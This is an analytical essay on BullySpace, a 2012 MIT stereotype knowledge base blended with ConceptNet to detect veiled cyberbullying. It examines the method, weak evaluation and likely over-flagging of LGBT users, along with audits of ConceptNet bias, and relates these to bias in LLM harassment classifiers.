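# Stereotypes in BullySpace and ConceptNet, and what they predict about bias in AI harassment detection

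## What BullySpace was and what it is asked to predict

BullySpace was a collection of a little over 200 statements about gender and sexuality. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab wrote it around 2012 so that a program could find bullying messages that contain no rude words. One message they worked from came from Formspring, a social networking site then popular with teenagers: "put on a wig and lipstick and be who you really are". A profanity filter would miss this message because every word is ordinary, and the tone could pass for encouragement. The insult depends on readers already knowing that people associate wigs and lipstick with women, or with men who want to dress as women, so the sender doesn't have to say it. Sent to a straight boy, the message casts doubt on his sexuality. Dinakar, Jones and colleagues (2012) noted in *Common Sense Reasoning for Detection, Prevention, and Mitigation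 of Cyberbullying* that the same words may be completely innocuous between openly gay people.

The full team was Karthik Dinakar, Birago Jones, Catherine Havasi, Henry Lieberman and Rosalind Picard. A year earlier, Lieberman, Dinakar and Jones had described the wider project, called Time Out, in *Let's Gang Up on Cyberbullying* (2011). Their paper already used a lipstick example, and they wanted software that would point out possible bullying without claiming certainty or accusing anyone. Bazelon reports in *How to Stop the Bullies*, a 2013 article for The Atlantic, that news stories about bullying reminded Lieberman of his own misery in middle school, and that he feared cyberbullying would wreck teenagers' social networks, as spam had once threatened to wreck email.

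Formspring supplied the data, which Bazelon describes as about a million posts that users or moderators had flagged. The team intended the system for moderators, who could not keep up with complaints, and for the teenagers sending and receiving the messages. Its flags were meant to bring a message to a person's attention or prompt the sender to reconsider. When Bazelon wrote, no site had deployed the system, so the evidence about its mistakes comes from the laboratory.

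In 2012, the few automated tools for detecting bullying on social networks mostly searched for profane words, and attempts to reuse spam filters produced many false alarms. Spam filters rely on spammers sending nearly the same text to many people, but a bully writes for one target. Dinakar and colleagues trained their own classifiers on YouTube comments, using mainly the words in each comment and little of their order. The classifiers did reasonably well on slurs and other recurring forms of abuse, but they failed on "they make beautiful girls, especially the one in the green top", a comment under a video of a skit by middle-school boys, and on "she will be good at pressing my shirt". Neither comment contains a hostile word, so a reader has to know what people conventionally expect of boys and girls to see the insult.

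The team therefore wrote that knowledge down. For the wig message they added five statements. Three tied lipstick, makeup and wigs to girls, in the form "lipstick is used by girls"; another classed lipstick as makeup, and the last tied toupees to men. They drew the whole set from Formspring messages that played on stereotypes about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Bazelon's article makes the set sound broader, with an example about an overweight child and six hamburgers, but the 2012 paper treats weight, race and intelligence as topics for which someone could build similar collections later. The team stressed more than once that they did not endorse the stereotypes. A program cannot recognize a taunt built on a stereotype without some representation of the stereotype, but that representation can also lead it to misread harmless talk about makeup.

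### From written statements to learned associations

Two hundred statements cover very little on their own, so the team merged them with ConceptNet, a much larger commonsense knowledge base, which stores everyday statements in a form a program can use. The merger let the program connect girls with mascara as well as makeup. ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense (OMCS), an MIT project that began in 1999 and collected statements from volunteers on the Internet. *Open Mind Commonsense Corpus* (Singh, 2000) announced the project's public website and invited anyone to contribute. According to Havasi's *Open Mind Common Sense*, the English collection eventually passed a million sentences. ConceptNet turns such sentences into a graph of assertions, each joining two concepts by a named relation. For example, *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) writes "a dog has a tail" as (dog,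 HasA, tail).

Volunteers had already been contributing stereotypes to OMCS, without any thought of bullying. According to OMCS, a girl is capable of doing housework and babysitting, and a boy of wrestling and playing video games. These are stereotype assertions, which link a social group to a trait, object or activity by convention, whether or not the person who typed them believes them. BullySpace thus drew on two sources of stereotypes, one that five researchers wrote on purpose and a larger one that came with ConceptNet. Other researchers have since measured bias in ConceptNet, but a percentage measured in a later version may not hold for ConceptNet 4, which the BullySpace team used. By version 5.5 the graph held more than 21 million assertions, of which 18.1 million came from Wiktionary, though Speer and colleagues say that much of its character still came from OMCS and from online games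 that collected similar statements.

An LLM classifier is a large language model that someone has prompted or fine-tuned to label text as hateful, toxic or harassing. The survey *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026) contrasts such models, which can work from plain-language instructions and a few examples in the prompt, with earlier classifiers, which often depended on hand-designed features or large sets of labeled examples. A critic of BullySpace could print every assertion the team wrote and strike out the bad ones. If an LLM associates lipstick with girls, it learned the association from its training text, and the association is spread across a vast number of numerical weights rather than written down as an assertion that someone could delete. Researchers have to infer such associations from what the model writes, or from how its labels change when they change a word. Asking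 the model for its reasons is of limited help because, as Wang and Song (2026) point out in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, the explanations that models give often diverge from the computation inside them.

The change of method did not eliminate the problem that BullySpace addressed. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three LLMs on YouTube comments and found that all three struggled with sarcasm and coded insults. Newer models may do better.

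### Errors and biases

A miss is abusive text that a classifier labels harmless. For example, Hy4 Preview, one of the LLMs that Wang and Song tested, missed "I really can't stand women like you." Over-flagging is the opposite error, labeling harmless text as abusive. It often involves reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. Another LLM in the study, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, eight of which contained a reclaimed slur.

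Upstream bias is a stereotyped association in the material a classifier is built on, whether a knowledge base, a set of word vectors or a pretrained model. The OMCS statement about girls and housework is an example. Downstream bias is a difference between groups in the finished classifier's errors. Wang and Song measured it by changing only the group named in hateful sentences. Hy4 Preview missed sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often, on average, than the same sentences about six other groups. It detected "I really can't stand trans people like you."

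Stereotypes in a knowledge base do not prove that a classifier using it treats groups unequally, because a stereotyped association may never affect a label. A classifier can also treat groups unequally for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, such as how its instructions define hate speech.

### Three meanings of "predict"

BullySpace and its parent ConceptNet could foretell the faults of LLM classifiers in three senses, which need different evidence.

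One prediction, about content, is that the newer systems contain similar stereotypes. Probes would support this if they showed LLMs linking the same groups to the same traits and objects as ConceptNet does. Missing links, reversed links, or links about other groups altogether would count against it. A general finding that both kinds of system are "biased" is too vague to help. A model's refusal to repeat a stereotype does not show that it lacks the association, since developers can train a model to decline. Even a clear positive result would be modest, because an LLM is trained on a great deal of writing about lipstick. It would be surprising if it had not connected lipstick with women, and it needs that connection to understand the wig message at all.

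A stronger claim is that stereotypes of this kind cause the classifier's errors. This could be true even if no LLM has ever read BullySpace's own 200 statements, but a list of associations is not enough to show it. The most telling evidence is an intervention in which researchers weaken or strengthen a stereotyped association, keep the training labels and instructions fixed, and check whether the gap between groups changes with it. If the gap stays the same, or changes only when they alter something else, that is evidence against the stereotype as the cause. Wang and Song found a rival cause in the instructions. When they added a definition of hate speech that did not mention immigration status to the prompt, Hy4 Preview's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points, although the model and its associations had not changed.

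Prediction can also mean that the newer system's errors fall on the same groups, and in the same direction, as the older system's, whatever the mechanism. This sense matters most to someone deciding which users to worry about, but it is also the easiest to satisfy by accident, because a stereotype does not fix the direction of an error. For example, a program that treats the association between girls and housework as fact will not register the remark about pressing a shirt as unusual, and will miss the insult. A program that treats talk of housework as a warning sign will catch that remark, but may also flag a friendly one about a girl who irons. Someone who checks the error rates without first predicting their direction can use the stereotype to explain either result.

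A fair test has to state in advance which group the errors will affect and whether the system will flag too much or too little. BullySpace's design suggests that it would over-flag friendly talk about makeup and clothes among gay people and others who do not follow gender conventions, a risk its authors partly acknowledged in their remark about openly gay people. The design also suggests that it would miss insults based on stereotypes nobody wrote down. LLM errors that match these expectations support the predicted pattern, while errors that fall equally on all groups, mainly on other groups, or in the opposite direction count against it.

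It is easy to read too much into a match such as the gap for women that Wang and Song measured. Researchers first reported the gap in 2021, in classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, and Wang and Song found it clearly in two of four LLMs in 2026. A pattern of error can therefore outlast a change of technology, which gives some hope of learning from older systems. But the gap is much weaker evidence about BullySpace in particular. The 2021 classifiers, like the LLMs, learned their associations from text rather than from a written list of stereotypes. And "I really can't stand women like you" does not depend on a stereotype about what women wear or do, so nothing in BullySpace's design would have led anyone to expect a miss there.

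### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have tested BullySpace and an LLM classifier on the same messages. The closest experiment is in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025), which used 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. About a third of the tweets carry implicit hate. One detector added word vectors derived from ConceptNet to a numerical representation of each tweet and learned from labeled examples. Another was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a since-superseded Google model, which was simply asked for a label. The ConceptNet detector reached 0.74 and Gemini 0.70 on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms.

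That result is weak support for ConceptNet. The same trained detector scored 0.72 without any ConceptNet vectors, so half of its lead over Gemini remained without them. That half may have come from training on similar tweets, which Gemini did not get. The vectors did not help the detector sort implicit hate into six types. It scored 0.50 with them and 0.51 without, while Gemini scored 0.26. More importantly, Brook and Markov compared overall performance and did not report errors by target group, and their ConceptNet detector contained none of the BullySpace assertions. Any argument from BullySpace to the biases of LLM classifiers is therefore an inference that has to combine evidence about knowledge bases with separate evidence about language models.

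## How BullySpace scored a message and how it was tested

For each message, BullySpace calculated how closely the words resembled four concepts: "good", "bad", "girl" and "boy". It did not classify the message as bullying or harmless, so a person then had to decide what the numbers meant. Its likely mistakes follow from how the team turned written statements into those four numbers.

### Writing the assertions

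Dinakar and colleagues looked for veiled insults among the flagged Formspring posts. They first removed posts with obvious profanity or hostility, using a ranked list of telltale words from classifiers they had trained on YouTube comments. Three annotators, including an educator who worked with middle-school children, then picked out posts that used stereotypes about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) people. The team based its assertions on posts like these.

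The team derived the neutral-sounding assertion "Lipstick is used by girls" from reading insults. Nobody collected a matching set of friendly posts about lipstick, so the assertions can't show how often people mention it without meaning any harm.

The assertion also doesn't explain why the wig message hurts. Dinakar and colleagues explain in their prose that in "a default heterosexual context", people dislike it when someone attributes the characteristics of the opposite sex to them. None of the five assertions about wigs and makeup expresses that dislike or records that the recipient is a straight boy, so whoever reads the score has to supply both facts.

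### Turning statements into numbers

The team converted the assertions into a matrix, a table of numbers in which each row stands for a concept and each column for a feature. A feature is a relation together with the concept at its other end, such as "is part of makeup". A cell is positive if someone has asserted that the concept has the feature, negative if someone has denied it, and zero if nobody has done either. To measure how similar two concepts are, the program multiplies their rows cell by cell and adds up the products. This total, called the dot product, is high for concepts that share many features.

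In *AnalogySpace*, Speer, Havasi and Lieberman explain that each assertion in ConceptNet starts with a confidence score of 1. The score rises when other volunteers enter the same statement or vote for it, and falls when they contradict it or vote against it. The score therefore reflects how readily people repeat a statement, so a popular stereotype can score highly even though it is a poor guide to any particular person. Negative statements could have recorded some exceptions, but they made up only 3.4% of the more than 250,000 assertions in ConceptNet at the time.

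In *Divisi*, Speer, Arnold and Havasi (2010) built a matrix from ConceptNet 4 with 12,564 concepts and 19,719 features. It has about 248 million cells, far more than volunteers could fill, so most are empty. AnalogySpace, the method that BullySpace used, fills some of the gaps by analogy. For example, if the knowledge base records that cats and dogs are both pets with fur and a tail, but mentions four legs only for dogs, the method infers from these similarities that cats probably have four legs too.

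The program does this with singular value decomposition, which rewrites the matrix A as a product of three others, A = UΣVᵀ. U gives the position of each concept along a set of new axes, V gives the position of each feature along the same axes, and Σ holds a weight for each axis. The program keeps only the k axes with the largest weights (k = 100 in BullySpace). Multiplying the shortened matrices gives an approximation of A. With so few axes, the approximation cannot preserve every separate fact, so concepts with similar rows become more alike and a feature of one spreads to its neighbors. Speer and colleagues interpret the axis with the largest weight in ConceptNet as desirability, with love, money and vacations toward one end and slavery and lost keys toward the other.

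This smoothing is good at exposing nonsense. Speer and colleagues used it to flag "Books taste good" as doubtful, because nothing else in the knowledge base supported it. For the same reason, it favors stereotypes, which tend to come in groups that support each other. If many statements connect makeup, dresses and jewelry with women, and a single volunteer mentions that male actors wear makeup, the method will tend to treat that volunteer's statement as noise.

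The inferences were fairly good on ordinary subjects. Speer and colleagues asked 40 students and recent graduates to rate statements from several sources. Statements inferred by AnalogySpace averaged 87.5 on a scale where random combinations scored 0 and statements from human contributors scored 100. In a stricter check on ConceptNet, Speer, Arnold and Havasi compared the method's ranking of pairs of statements with people's rankings. With 100 axes, the two agreed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither test measured results for statements about gender separately.

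### How a stereotype reached mascara

The team joined its small collection to ConceptNet using blending, a technique that Havasi, Pustejovsky and colleagues developed in *Digital Intuition* (2009) for combining knowledge from different sources. Blending lines up two matrices so that each concept has the same row in both and each feature has the same column. The program multiplies each matrix by a weight, adds the two, and applies singular value decomposition to the sum. Because both sources share one set of axes, a fact from one can affect inferences about the other.

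This works only if the sources overlap. Arnold and Lieberman (2010) show in *Cross-Domain Scruffy Inference* that when two matrices have no rows or columns in common, their axes generally stay separate and no information passes between them. Their example is an English and a French knowledge base without a dictionary. BullySpace did overlap with ConceptNet, because its assertions used everyday words that ConceptNet also contained.

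The weights are harder to choose. Without extra weight, a little over 200 assertions would have almost no influence on a matrix built from hundreds of thousands. *Coarse Word-Sense Disambiguation Using Common Sense* (Havasi, Speer and Pustejovsky, 2010) points out that the relative size of the numbers in two sources makes a huge difference to the result. Its rule of thumb is to choose weights that make the heaviest axis of each source equally important. Arnold and Lieberman found, in a simplified case, that this gave the most interaction between the sources. Dinakar and colleagues gave their stereotype matrix double "post-weight". The term suggests that they doubled the weight after the usual balancing, but they don't say so explicitly.

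A toy example, with numbers that do not come from BullySpace, shows the effect. Its matrix combines the five BullySpace assertions about wigs and makeup, each counted as 2, with a single ConceptNet statement, that mascara is part of makeup, counted as 1. The matrix has three axes, with weights of about 3.72, 2.00 and 1.78. The table gives each cell before and after the program discards the lightest axis.

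| Concept | Used by girls | Part of makeup | Used by men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 2 → 2.41 | 2 → 1.09 | 0 → 0 |
| Makeup | 2 → 1.66 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0 |
| Wig | 2 → 1.66 | 0 → 0.75 | 0 → 0 |
| Toupee | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| Mascara | 0 → 0.38 | 1 → 0.17 | 0 → 0 |

Nobody had stated who uses mascara, but after the reduction it has a link of 0.38 to girls. Lipstick is both part of makeup and used by girls, so the heaviest axis combines those two features. Mascara is also part of makeup, so it acquires some of the link to girls. Toupee shares no features with the other items and keeps its separate link to men. The real merger with ConceptNet also linked mascara to girls.

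The toy also produces errors. It gives wigs a false link of 0.75 to "part of makeup", and it links mascara more strongly to girls than to makeup, although mascara's only stated link was to makeup. A large matrix with 100 axes should blur individual facts less, but the amount of blurring depends on settings that the designers choose. With equal weights in the toy, the toupee axis would be the lightest, so the program would discard it instead and mascara's link to girls would stay at zero. Dinakar and colleagues report results for only one weighting and one number of axes, so it is unclear how far BullySpace's stereotypes would have spread under other settings.

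Blending therefore makes BullySpace less different from a large language model (LLM). A critic reading the five written assertions about wigs and makeup would not find mascara in them. Once the team blended its assertions with ConceptNet, some of the program's stereotypes existed only as positions along 100 numerical axes. They were still far easier to trace than associations in an LLM, because someone could remove an assertion, repeat the calculation and see what changed.

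### From the matrix to a message

The program first removed stop words (very common words that language software often ignores) from each new message and separated the remaining words from punctuation. In the wig message, this step would probably have deleted most of "be who you really are", the half that turns a remark about clothes into one about identity. The program then looked for concepts that had a row in the blended matrix and could not score any others.

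Next, the program took the dot product of each concept with the four reference concepts, which Dinakar and colleagues call canonical concepts. "Good" and "bad" stood for positive and negative feeling, and "girl" and "boy" for gender. It then normalized the results to get an overall measure for the message. In the toy example, the column "used by girls" can stand in for the concept "girl". Adding the values for wig and lipstick gives 4.07, compared with 0 for men.

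This kind of total ignores word order and grammar. Havasi and colleagues, who averaged the words of a sentence in a related program, acknowledge that simple averaging treats all the words in a sentence as similar to one another, which they may not be. Ignoring word order and grammar was a more serious problem for BullySpace, because whether a remark is an insult depends on who says it to whom. "You look great in lipstick" and "my sister looks great in lipstick" contain much the same concepts, so the program would give them similar scores.

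Dinakar and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two questions. The first is "Did you go shopping yesterday?" Shopping scored closer to "girl" than to "boy", and closer to "good" than to "bad", since ConceptNet's volunteers mostly considered it pleasant. The authors infer from these scores that the comment is fairly innocent.

The other example reads "Hey Brandon, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" "Gorgeous" and "beauty salon" pulled the score overwhelmingly toward "girl". Because "gorgeous" is a compliment, a program that looked only for negative language would misread the message. The authors conclude that the message, if sent to a boy, might be a way of accusing him of being effeminate and would deserve further scrutiny.

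Both questions lean toward "girl", and neither has hostile wording. The salon question leans more strongly, but the paper gives no cut-off at which a lean becomes suspicious. The verdicts differ mainly because the one on the salon question is conditional. It is a candidate for bullying if the recipient is a boy, but the four numbers don't include the recipient's gender. A reader can guess it from the name Brandon, but the program had no step for working out whom a message addressed. If the name had a row in the matrix, it would have counted as one more concept, probably raising the "boy" score and making the message look less suspicious.

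*Let's Gang Up on Cyberbullying*, by Lieberman, Dinakar and Jones, gives an earlier example: "You look like a fashion model!!!!" The program found no profanity in the sentence and gave it a "girl" score of about 165.6, on a scale without the later normalization. The paper describes the sentence as possible bullying when it is directed at a straight male. A program would need to know the recipient's sexual orientation as well as gender to reach that conclusion.

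### Who would receive the false alarms

Suppose a girl gets the salon question from her best friend, a straight boy gets it from a classmate who is mocking him, and a gay boy gets it from a gay friend who likes his haircut. The three messages get the same score because their words are the same, so any cut-off that catches the mockery also flags the two friendly messages. Adjusting the assertions or the weights can't separate the three cases, because the difference between them isn't in the text.

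A designer might add the recipient's gender and flag messages that lean toward "girl" only when they go to a boy or a man. Bazelon similarly suggests that BullySpace might distinguish insults from admiration by evaluating personal information that users share. In the example, the gender rule would stop flagging the girl's message but still flag the gay boy's. The remaining false alarms would affect boys and men who receive friendly remarks about makeup, clothes or beauty, including gay friends, actors, drag performers and straight boys who like fashion. The program could also flag friends' compliments to a transgender girl whose account still listed her as male. If the designer applied the same rule in reverse, the program would also flag friendly remarks to girls about wrestling or video games, since OMCS associates both with boys.

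Information about sexual orientation and friendship would help further, but it is harder to obtain. Many teenagers do not state their orientation on a profile, and the same two people can tease each other affectionately one day and cruelly the next. Dinakar and colleagues acknowledged that the wig message may be harmless between openly gay people, who do not fit the "default heterosexual context", but the scoring method could not represent that exception.

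This prediction of over-flagging, based on BullySpace's design, covers which harmless messages should score high and for which recipients, but not how often this would happen. A test on harmless messages could have provided an estimate.

### The test on fifty insults

The test contained no messages that anyone had identified as harmless. Dinakar and colleagues asked the same three annotators to find Formspring posts that contained no profanity and implicitly attacked, insulted or speculated about the victim's sexuality. The annotators found 61, and the team used 50. Formspring's users or moderators had already flagged all of them, so the team did not ask the annotators to judge whether a post was bullying.

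The program calculated how similar each post was to "girl" and "boy", and the annotators said whether they agreed with the resulting scores. In a later summary of the work, Dinakar and colleagues give the counts:

| Annotator | Agreed with the scores | Disagreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| Second | 38 | 12 | 76% |
| Third | 34 | 16 | 68% |

The three annotators agreed with the program in 107 of 150 judgments, or about 71%, which is evidence that the matrix captured associations people recognize. For example, an annotator might agree that a remark about lipstick should score closer to "girl" than to "boy". But the judgment would be the same whether the remark was an insult or a compliment, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how often the program detected bullying.

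The annotators also saw the program's scores before giving their opinion. People asked whether they agree with a score may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. A stronger procedure would have collected the annotators' own ratings first, then compared them with the program's.

Another weakness is that the test posts came from the same Formspring collection as the assertions. Dinakar and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 50 test posts separate from those they read while writing BullySpace. If some posts were in both sets, they were partly testing BullySpace on posts its assertions had been written to cover. For their YouTube classifiers, by contrast, they took the test comments from videos not used in training.

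Most importantly for bias, the test could not measure the over-flagging rate, the share of harmless messages that a program flags, because that requires a set of harmless messages. A program that flagged every message on the site would have caught all 50 insults. In an invented example, a program checks 10,000 harmless messages about makeup and fashion along with 50 insults, and catches 40 of the insults. If it flags 5% of the harmless messages, moderators receive 540 flags, 500 of them mistaken. If it flags 0.1%, they receive 50 flags, 10 of them mistaken. The test results are compatible with either rate.

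The researchers designed the test with a narrower use in mind. They wanted the scores to help moderators prioritize posts that someone had already reported. Reported posts contain a larger share of real bullying than the site as a whole, so the lack of harmless messages in the test matters less for that purpose, although people sometimes report posts mistakenly or maliciously. It matters much more for the team's other proposal, to warn people before they send a hurtful message, because a program that does this has to check ordinary conversations, including friendly ones about makeup.

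### Where the figure of 80% came from

In their conclusion, Dinakar and colleagues write that their methods can reach "accuracies approaching 80%" in identifying potentially bullying messages. They apply this figure to several techniques, including BullySpace, and do not say which experiment produced it. None of the BullySpace figures is an accuracy in this sense, and even the annotator who agreed most often with its scores agreed with only 76% of them.

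The most likely source is one of the team's YouTube classifiers, which used neither BullySpace nor ConceptNet. In *Modeling the Detection of Textual Cyberbullying* (2011), Dinakar, Reichart and Lieberman divided the comments into three topics (sexuality, race and culture, and intelligence), then tested several kinds of classifier on 200 new comments for each topic. According to the later summary, JRip, a program that learns a set of rules, correctly labeled 80% of the comments about sexuality, 68% of those about race and culture, and 70% of those about intelligence.

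The 80% accuracy was the highest in any of the experiments. For comparison, 873 of the 1,500 comments in the sexuality collection were not attacks, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been right 58% of the time if the test comments had the same mix. The team had also kept only comments on which the annotators reached at least moderate agreement, which probably removed some of the ambiguous remarks that make moderation difficult.

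Bazelon reports the figure differently, writing that BullySpace caught "about 80 percent" of the insults that human testers had flagged and missed the most indirect taunts. The published experiments do not support this claim. The 80% figure is an accuracy, which counts harmless comments labeled correctly as well as insults caught, and a program other than BullySpace achieved it.

### Two errors from the test

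One of the 50 posts read "George Michael or Elton John?" The program gave it an extremely high score for "boy" because both singers are men. All three annotators understood the question as an insinuation about the recipient's sexuality, since both singers are openly gay. Dinakar and colleagues blame a lack of relevant data and say the program would need more reference concepts than "girl" and "boy".

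The second, more fundamental explanation is that BullySpace represented an insult about sexual orientation as a mismatch between a person's gender and the things someone associates with that person. This works for taunts about lipstick or wigs, but a taunt that names two gay singers involves no such mismatch. If the recipient is a boy, a high "boy" score makes the message look ordinary. Adding more assertions about the singers would improve their position in the matrix, but a program that compares every message with only "girl" and "boy" still couldn't represent what the taunt implies. Later systems have tried to avoid this limitation by stating the implied stereotype in words.

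The other error concerned "why did you stop wearing makeup?" The program gave 60.7% for "girl" and 32.2% for "boy", and the annotators disagreed with the balance between them. The authors do not say which number the annotators thought too high. They trace the problem to how ConceptNet scores an assertion, which is by how often people enter it, and suggest that an assertion's weight should depend on context. For example, makeup and costumes are associated with the performing arts whatever the performer's gender.

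That suggestion addresses a source of over-flagging. A boy in a school play will get many remarks about makeup, and a program that recognized the context could ignore them. But it would have to recognize the context from a short message, and the play may be mentioned only in an earlier message or nowhere online. The authors also imagined collecting more assertions from users and moderators. These contributors could describe taunts that the five researchers had never heard, but they could also add stereotypes that the team would not have chosen. The stereotypes they repeated most would then get higher confidence scores.

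Both errors concern LGBT stereotypes, which BullySpace covered. The team had written nothing comparable on other subjects. Dinakar and colleagues list a comment about an immigrant community among those the 2011 YouTube classifiers got wrong: "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns". It contains no profanity, and its meaning depends on a stereotype about immigrants and manual work. BullySpace's assertions would not have helped, and the reference concepts "girl" and "boy" are not relevant. Until someone built similar collections for other topics, with suitable reference concepts for each, the system was likely to miss harassment of groups outside the collection. LGBT users also faced the risk of false alarms.

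### The word "queer" in the other classifier

The YouTube classifiers connected LGBT people with abuse differently. They all used general features, such as profanity, words with negative associations and common grammatical patterns. Each classifier also used words and phrases that occurred often in the training comments on its topic. For the sexuality classifier, Dinakar and colleagues mention "fruity" and "queer" as two such features, because people used them as abuse.

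This choice reflected how people wrote in the training comments, where someone shouting "queer" often meant it as an insult. But many people also use "queer" to describe themselves. A classifier that treats the word as evidence of abuse may flag "I'm queer and happy", especially if its training comments contained few sentences like it. The team did not report an error rate for such sentences, so we don't know how often this classifier got them wrong. Later researchers found that many trained classifiers wrongly treated identity words as signs of abuse.

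The classifier's use of "queer" as a feature did not depend on the stereotypes written into BullySpace. Deleting every BullySpace assertion would leave that feature in place, and removing the feature would not change BullySpace's association of lipstick with girls. Either part of the project could therefore cause over-flagging of LGBT users, and a single flagged user's complaint would not be enough to tell which part was responsible. That makes it harder to treat the project as a precedent for stereotype-based errors in particular. If a modern classifier over-flags gay users, the fault might resemble the assertions about lipstick or the much simpler use of "queer" as a warning sign.

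### The authors' defense

The team's statement that it did not endorse the stereotypes is persuasive about its motives. A moderator who recognizes the wig message as a taunt uses the same stereotype without approving of it. But a false alarm depends on the score and what the site does with it, so it would affect a gay teenager whatever the programmers believed.

The team also said in its defense that the scores would only rank reported messages, and moderators would make the decisions. For users, it proposed "reflective interfaces" that encourage people to think again. Someone about to post a harsh comment might see "That's sounds harsh! Are you sure you want to send that?" or a button reading "Send to 770 people". The site could also delay a message to give the sender time to withdraw it, or show the recipient a link to advice. Lieberman told Bazelon that software can simply delete spam,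 but that bullying raises questions of free speech: "We don't want to censor kids, or ban them from a site."

These choices would have made each mistake less harmful. A needless question before sending a joke about wigs does less harm than losing an account. But the mistakes would still affect the same people and add up. A teenager whose friends often talk about makeup could see the question several times a day, while classmates who talk about football never see it.

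Repetition could even make the program more confident. *Let's Gang Up on Cyberbullying* suggests that confidence might increase if a pattern recurs over time, seems to be escalating or has a consistently negative tone. Escalation or a negative tone would help to separate bullying from friendship, but recurrence alone would not, because friends repeat themselves too.

Some proposed responses were also less gentle than a question. Dinakar and colleagues' options for displaying a flagged comment include hiding it from the public or holding it for a moderator. They also proposed a dashboard showing where bullying was spreading, and suggested that a site could give schools and police a version without users' names. According to Bazelon, Lieberman was wary of any use that would release children's names to authorities outside the network. Removing names protects individuals, but if the program repeatedly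 mistook friendly conversations for anti-gay bullying, a school would still get an exaggerated picture of the problem.

The team tried its interface on five people, using an imitation of Facebook called Fakebook. The participants read a staged conversation in which John bullied Jenny while Maria looked on, then answered questions from each character's position. The experimenters had told them beforehand that John was the bully and Jenny the victim. All five agreed, four of them strongly, that advice tailored to the situation would be useful to Jenny. When they imagined being John, four agreed that the links had made them reflect on his behavior, and one disagreed. The team did not test how people would react if a friendly message, such as one from a gay teenager about a wig, set off the same warning.

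## What audits of ConceptNet found

The five people on the BullySpace team wrote their own assertions one at a time, but ConceptNet supplied hundreds of thousands more, too many for them to check. In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) at the University of Southern California tried to measure how many of ConceptNet's statements praise or disparage a social group. They also examined GenericsKB, a collection of general statements crawled from public websites, and they call their work the first study of bias in two large commonsense knowledge bases. The paper's title comes from the ConceptNet assertion (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest).

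### How the audit worked

The researchers began with 329 target words, most of them from StereoSet, a set of sentences for testing language models for stereotypes. About 160 of the words are nationalities and places, 120 are professions, 40 are gender words such as "woman" and "stepfather", and ten concern religion. The researchers collected every assertion in ConceptNet 5.7 that contained one of these words, more than 100,000 in all, and about 30,000 sentences from GenericsKB.

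The team used two classifiers that work on sentences, so it first converted each assertion into a sentence. For example, (American, IsA, citizen_of_America) became "American is a citizen of America". The team then masked the group word, because such classifiers have their own biases and might rate a sentence as negative just because it contains "Muslim". Both classifiers labeled each masked sentence positive, negative or neutral. VADER, which uses fixed rules, measured sentiment, the emotional tone of the words. A fine-tuned BERT model measured "regard", which is meant to capture how good or bad a sentence makes the group in it look.

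Mehrabi and colleagues count a negative label as prejudice and a positive one as favoritism. For each target word t, they calculate

O⁻(t) = 100 × (negative statements about t) ÷ (all statements about t)

and O⁺(t) in the same way from the positive statements. They call these percentages overgeneralization, because "lawyers are dishonest" attributes a trait to every lawyer. Ideally both would be zero, since the researchers object to flattering generalizations as well as hostile ones.

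Their other measure, disparity, compares the targets with each other. It is the variance of the percentages:

D = the average, over all targets, of (O(t) − Ō)²

Here Ō is the mean percentage. D is zero if every target has the same percentage, even a high one. The researchers also applied the formula to the number of statements per target, to see whether a knowledge base covers some groups less than others.

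### The rates, and a misleading headline

In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were positive or negative by sentiment and 3.4% by regard. In GenericsKB, the figures were 36.5% and 38.6%.

The last of these numbers became the best known. The headline of *'That's Just Common Sense'* (Gruet, 2022), an article on the university's website, said researchers had found bias in "up to 38.6%" of the facts used by AI. That figure is for GenericsKB, and the article gives 3.4% for ConceptNet. A hurried reader could easily attach the higher figure to ConceptNet, because the article describes it as the most popular database of its kind. Both figures count favorable statements as well as unfavorable ones, and both cover only statements about the target words.

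ConceptNet's lower rate does not prove that its volunteers were less prejudiced than people who write web pages. Much of ConceptNet 5 is dictionary material, such as synonyms, translations and derived words, which expresses no opinion about anyone but enlarges the total and so lowers the percentage. The *en british* entry, for example, includes "britishness", "britishize" and the word for "British" in more than a dozen languages. Mehrabi and colleagues did not calculate a separate rate for the statements volunteers typed in.

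By regard, the average share of neutral statements also varied by category, from 97.8% for origin to 94.1% for gender, 90.0% for religion and 87.0% for professions. Among professions, CEOs tended to attract praise and politicians blame. But professions, the least neutral category, matter little for harassment detection, where the main worry is unequal treatment of groups defined by sex, religion, ethnicity or sexuality.

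Some words scored much worse than average. Negative regard reached 17% for one ConceptNet target, and positive sentiment reached 30%. Mehrabi and colleagues single out "muslim" for its high share of negative statements. But the number of statements per target ranged from none to thousands, and the reported variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 376, larger than the average of roughly 310. Percentages based on few statements are unstable. A word with four statements, one negative, scores 25%, and the disparity formula weights that word the same as one with thousands.

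### Testing the measure

To check the classifiers, the researchers had three crowdworkers label each of about 1,000 ConceptNet statements as prejudice, favoritism or neutral. They also tested a simple keyword list for comparison. Below, recall is the share of statements people labeled as prejudice that the method also flagged, and precision is the share of statements the method flagged as prejudice that people also labeled that way.

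| Method, on ConceptNet | Recall for prejudice | Precision for prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Regard | 0.698 | 0.342 |
| Sentiment | 0.264 | 0.531 |
| Keyword list | 0.105 | 0.470 |

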